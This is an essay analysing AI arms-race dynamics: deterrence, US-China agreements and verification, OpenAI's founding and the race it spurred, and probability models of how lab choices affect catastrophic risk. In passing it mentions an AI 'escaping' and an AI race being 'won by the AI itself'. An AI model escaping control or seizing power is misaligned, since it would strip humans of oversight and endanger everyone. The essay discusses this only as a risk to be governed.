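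Critics have disputed almost every step of the argument. David Abecassis argued that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months or years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues objected that a country has little to lose by racing, since it would be about as badly off giving up its project as having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would still slow the country, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. That seems right, but a threat that only slows a determined racer is much weaker than the name suggests.

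*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat to them would be a missile strike, and a crisis could easily turn into a war. Better security, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want in order to protect the lead, would make this situation more likely.

This complicates the argument for a decisive lead, because a larger lead is not always better. A lead of a few weeks leaves almost no time for safety work, but a lead that would let one country dominate its rivals gives them a reason to attack. Aschenbrenner saw this danger and wanted to offer China a deal, partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. A leader that openly used its lead to work on safety would probably alarm its rivals less than one that rushed ahead, provided they could tell the difference.

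### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026. After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel, which the White House had included in a fact sheet. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

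In November the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

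None of this commits either country to build more slowly, and neither side can check an unwritten promise about guardrails. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten limits on trade to get a mutual deal. If this is right, the United States cannot both keep its whole lead and have an agreement. Export controls would then be most valuable as something to trade away, which is not how Amodei presents them.

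### What checking a limit would require

Each government would need to detect and respond to a violation before the violator gained too much of an advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the time available for this the breakout time, which is how long a country needs to advance secretly past the permitted level. If a hidden project could gain a decisive advantage in six months, yearly inspections could come too late.

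Katzke and Futerman think the largest projects would be easy to find. Satellites can detect data centres being built, and the centres' electricity use is hard to hide. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further checks. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest chips that confirm their location, and AI-assisted inspections.

Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors have to get closer to learn that, and may then see things the host wants to hide, such as military work. Katzke and Futerman take this trade-off from research on why arms control is rare. The trade-off is worst for technologies that look the same in civilian and military use and that a country uses everywhere, which describes AI in general. They hope that a superintelligence project would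 stand out by its size, and suggest that countries keep their largest training sites apart from military computers so that inspectors could visit safely.

That hope has weakened since they wrote. They warned that better methods, or training spread over many sites, would make projects harder to spot. Kaplan has since written that outsiders usually overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses to train its models. Checking compliance with a limit on methods or on automated research would therefore require people inside the labs. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this in America, but it seems unlikely that Beijing would let Americans inspect DeepSeek or that Washington would let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI.

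It would be easier to start by counting chips, though the smuggling cases show that the United States has lost track of some of its own. A system that let both governments locate the chips would help enforce export controls now and a treaty later. The American think tank IFP recommends using the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance. Governments could do this before agreeing on any limit.

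## The founding of OpenAI and the argument that AI will be built anyway

People who want a large American lead over China usually assume that somebody will build superintelligence whether or not the United States does. OpenAI's founders made a similar assumption about Google in 2015. Their emails, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, show how that assumption led them to start another lab.

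### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. The exchange is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the released messages.

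The founders planned to be careful as well as fast. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and said they would support all regulation. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

They were also competing from the start. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counter-offer, and he asked Musk whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

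The non-profit structure did not last. In a timeline published during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it perhaps "another reason to change course". He and the other founders agreed to create a for-profit company, but he wanted majority ownership and full control, and they refused. He left in February 2018, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm a year later.

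This is one side's account of a legal dispute, which Musk lost before a jury in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the emails support its main point. The founders had designed a lab with no duty to make money, and they gave up that design within four years to keep up with Google. The strong version of the claim that competition overrides individual choices predicts this. On the other hand, OpenAI needed billions only because it had decided to compete at the front, and a lab that studied only safety could have stayed much smaller. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, wrote in 2017 that it had to have the best AI results every year.

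The board also found its power hard to use. In November 2023 it tried to remove Altman because some directors no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. The New York Times (2023) reports that the board backed down after five days, under pressure from large investors and from employees who threatened to leave with him.

### Three chatbots and one release

By the autumn of 2022, at least three companies had a capable chatbot. Anthropic had finished training the first Claude that summer and was holding it back. Google had built a system called LMChat about a year before ChatGPT, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who was on the team and now runs OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Sottiaux recalls that Google was too nervous to release it and barred DeepMind from launching anything that might hurt Google's business (Jay, 2026, *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*). OpenAI released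 ChatGPT on 30 November.

ChatGPT had a million users in five days, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, and Google declared a "code red". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that the company's agenda changed in nine days, and that its top lawyer had to talk the executives who reviewed new technology out of their usual caution. Google also set up a "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, according to a company presentation quoted in Khaleej Times. Meta employees wrote memos asking for quicker approvals, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

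Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023. "The race starts today," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters, including one from Platformer. He hoped Google would respond and said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

Google's response to ChatGPT is some of the clearest evidence that competition makes companies less careful. Pichai ran Google both before and after ChatGPT's release, and the company already had the technology. The main difference was that a rival had released a popular product.

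The three companies' earlier decisions are evidence against the strong version of the argument, though. Anthropic is a better comparison for OpenAI than Google, which had a search business to protect. Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people with much to gain from going first, and Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, thinks that waiting probably cost it billions of dollars. It still chose to wait, within a few months of OpenAI's choice to release. OpenAI's release alone was enough to give the public a powerful chatbot in 2022.

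### What the founders changed

Observatory's *How the Rise of Generative AI Rewrote the Rules for Tech Startups* dates the technology giants' rivalry over AI to about a decade before ChatGPT, so OpenAI's founders did not start it. They probably did change when companies began to hurry. Just before ChatGPT came out, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", according to Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Fanatical Futurist (2025) repeats his later remark that if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer".

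Nobody can say how much longer Google would have waited without pressure from OpenAI. Google was partly protecting its profits, and another rival might soon have forced it to act. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, which makes OpenAI look easy to replace. But Anthropic might not have existed without OpenAI. Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues left OpenAI to found it, and Perrigo reports that Amodei had come to worry that market incentives could undermine safety.

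OpenAI also led to xAI, which Musk started in March 2023. AIChief notes that he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development while he was launching the company. He also gave safety as a reason for starting it. In a Fox News interview that April, he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it.

Three of the four labs whose leaders called for a slowdown in 2026 trace back to the 2015 decision to found OpenAI. That decision greatly changed which labs are competing, and the number of competitors affects the danger. In the 2013 race model, with μ = *e* = 1 and no information, the risk of disaster rises from zero with one team, which has no reason to cut corners, to 75 percent with four. Adding a second team raises the risk to about 12 percent even if that team is fully careful, because the first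 team now has a competitor.

The founders could answer that the model leaves out what they feared most, which was a single winner becoming a dictator. Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world. Someone with that fear could reasonably accept a higher risk of accidents in exchange for a second lab. It is doubtful that OpenAI provided that protection, since it has not stopped Google from becoming a leader in AI. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman declared his own code red over Google's Gemini models in December 2025.

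### If I do not, someone else will

Altman's first email is an example of the replaceability argument: if I do not build this, someone else will, so my building it makes little difference, and does some good if I am more careful than my replacement would have been.

The argument depends on who would build the system instead, and when. Suppose a founder would build a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and there is an 80 percent chance that another lab builds one if the founder stays out. If that lab is careless and its system has a 20 percent chance of disaster, staying out leaves a 16 percent risk, so the founder should go ahead. But if the other lab takes two years longer, and safety research has cut its system's risk to 5 percent by then, staying out leaves a risk of only 4 percent.

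Even the first calculation assumes that the founder's lab replaces the other lab, but Google stayed in the field after OpenAI arrived. If the founder builds a system and the careless lab still has an 80 percent chance of building one too, the total risk is about 24 percent, compared with 16 percent if the founder had stayed out. The replaceability argument is therefore much stronger for someone taking an existing job than for someone starting a new lab. Nobody had to found OpenAI, but if an engineer turns down a job there, a slightly weaker applicant will probably take it.

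In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who studies the future of AI, questions the assumption that somebody will build it. She writes that if you fear someone will build a machine that takes over the world and destroys humanity, you might try to build another machine that takes over first without destroying humanity, or you might try to prevent people from building such machines, at least while nobody is sure how dangerous they are. She thinks the second option is obvious enough to deserve some consideration. Altman had apparently considered it, but his email gives no reasons for rejecting it.

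Humanity has held back from some things it could probably do. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. Restraint is harder with AI, because it could give a company or an army more of an advantage than a cloned baby would.

The size of that advantage is also open to doubt. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that, unlike an ordinary arms race, which one side can win, an AI race may be won by the AI itself. If so, it matters little which lab builds it first, and the fact that someone else will build it anyway is no longer a reason to hurry.

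### When the belief creates the race

Expecting a race can also help to cause one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) worry that either an actual race or mere talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They accept that the talk has a real basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and governments were announcing that they wanted to lead.

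The claim that "they will build it anyway" changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. But in an assurance game, each lab's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful, and the claim is about that likelihood. A lab that believes this claim will race, which gives its rivals good reason to believe the same about the lab.

Musk's advice to overestimate competitors has a similar effect if everybody follows it. Suppose two labs each want only to match the other's speed, but each overestimates that speed by 20 percent. If they take turns adjusting, the pace will be about 2.5 times as fast after five adjustments. The United States similarly overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces.

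There are signs of this in AI, too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified in Musk's lawsuit that people at Google DeepMind also felt they were in a race they "couldn't pull out of", according to PC Gamer. OpenAI's founders had been racing to beat DeepMind. In June 2026 Hassabis said he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and called for "smart regulation", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

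Still, the effect of the belief is hard to separate from the effect of the money at stake. ChatGPT threatened Google's main business, and Google would probably have responded even if nobody had described AI development as a race. The belief seems to have mattered most in 2015, when there was no such product and DeepMind was mainly a research lab. Without that belief, the founders would have had much less reason to start OpenAI.

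### From fixed care to unimportant choices

If the founders were right that nobody could stop AI, it may seem that nothing people decide now matters much. The argument goes like this:

1. Competition fixes how much care developers take, whoever they are.
2. The amount of care fixes how AI turns out.
3. So AI would turn out the same way whoever ran the labs, which makes the outcome overdetermined.
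4. A choice is pivotal only if a different choice would have changed the outcome.
5. So the choices people make about AI now are not pivotal.

The first premise is the strong version, and the different decisions of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022 count against it. The second is too simple, because luck and the difficulty of the technical problem also matter. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because step 3 covers only who runs the labs, while step 5 covers everyone's choices, including a government's choice to change the rules of the competition.

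The conclusion would matter a lot to people who think we live at what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the hinge of history. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that many longtermists he knew, who judge actions mainly by their effects on the very distant future, would put the probability that this is the most influential century ever above 30 percent (*Are we living at the most influential time in history?*). He disagreed, and in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) he argues that the claim is false, partly because humanity may have a vast number of centuries ahead, and any one of them is unlikely to be the most influential. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments and finds his definition of an influential time ambiguous.

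The argument from competition doesn't depend on how many centuries there will be. If it is right, this century may still settle humanity's future, but nobody alive can affect how. MacAskill wanted a definition that would help altruists decide whether to spend their money on doing good now or invest it for later. That decision depends on how much people can change, so an eventful century could still be a bad time to spend.

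MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) calls an event contingent to the extent that it would not have happened anyway. Newton's invention of calculus was not very contingent, because Leibniz invented it independently. If OpenAI brought chatbots forward by one year and people use them for a hundred, OpenAI is responsible for only 1 percent of the time that people have chatbots, and by that measure its founders hardly mattered. But if powerful AI arrives a year before anyone knows how to control it, OpenAI could be responsible for that whole year, and what happens during it could determine everything afterward.

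### Five labs and one rule

Suppose that five labs each have a 0.9 chance of building a dangerous system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999. With four labs, it is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 0.9999, so closing one lab or refusing to found it would barely reduce the chance.

If a common rule cuts each lab's chance of building a dangerous system to 0.2, the chance that at least one of the five builds one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. This overall chance changes little when a single lab acts differently, but much more when all of them do. The table shows how it changes as the labs adopt the rule one at a time.

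| Labs following the rule | Chance of at least one dangerous system | Reduction due to the latest lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99999 | |
| 1 | 0.99992 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.99936 | 0.00056 |
| 3 | 0.99488 | 0.00448 |
| 4 | 0.95904 | 0.03584 |
| 5 | 0.67232 | 0.28672 |

Each lab that adopts the rule reduces the risk eight times as much as the one before it. The first lab achieves almost nothing by itself, while the last removes 29 percentage points of risk for the same sacrifice. How much a lab's choice matters therefore depends on what the others have done. The first lab may matter more than the table shows, however, if others follow its example.

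These results depend on the assumptions. If each lab's chance were 0.1 instead of 0.9, closing one of the five would cut the total risk from 0.41 to 0.34, which is a large reduction for one decision. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because labs share methods and hire each other's staff. If their systems were either all dangerous or all safe, the risk would be 0.9 with any number of labs, and closing one would not reduce it. The common rule would then help even more, cutting the risk from 0.9 to 0.2.

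The example also shows why "someone else would have done it" is a weak excuse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shot changes whether the victim dies, but together they kill the victim. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself.

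### Small chances and fixed choices

Closing one lab in the example reduces the risk by 9 in 100,000. If a dangerous system would kill all eight billion people, that saves 720,000 lives on average. On this view, an individual's choice can matter enormously even when the outcome would almost certainly happen anyway.

But founders can use the same reasoning. When Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, he wrote that the chance of its becoming a counterweight to Google was small but "just isn't zero" (Fortune, 2024). A tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe seemed to justify another competitor, even though that competitor might also have a tiny chance of causing one. Large stakes make both chances matter more, but we can't tell from the stakes which chance is larger. The estimate of 9 in 100,000 is also no more reliable than the guess of 0.9 it depends on.

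A more serious objection is that competition may also determine what people can do together. The labs would need a government to impose the common rule, and governments compete with each other. Dafoe's account of selection by war and trade applies to states at least as much as to companies. The failure to control the atomic bomb after 1945 and the European Union's decision to postpone part of its AI Act both fit this objection. Airliner certification does not, because fierce competitors have operated under a strict common rule for decades.

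Even if a common rule is unlikely, working towards one may deserve more effort than trying to close any single lab. In the example, the rule reduces the risk by about 0.33, so raising the chance of getting it by just 0.03 percentage points does slightly more good than closing a lab. Anyone claiming that collective choices don't matter either would have to argue that nobody can raise the chance even that much. The history of arms control makes a strict rule look improbable, but it is far from showing that nobody can make one slightly more likely.

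What is possible may also change as a field grows. Structural biologists could keep rivals away from each other's crystals when their field was small, but lost that ability as it grew. If the number of labs in the example grew from five to twenty, the chance of at least one dangerous system under the same rule would rise from 67 to 99 percent. To bring it back to 67 percent, the rule would have to cut each lab's chance to about 5 percent.
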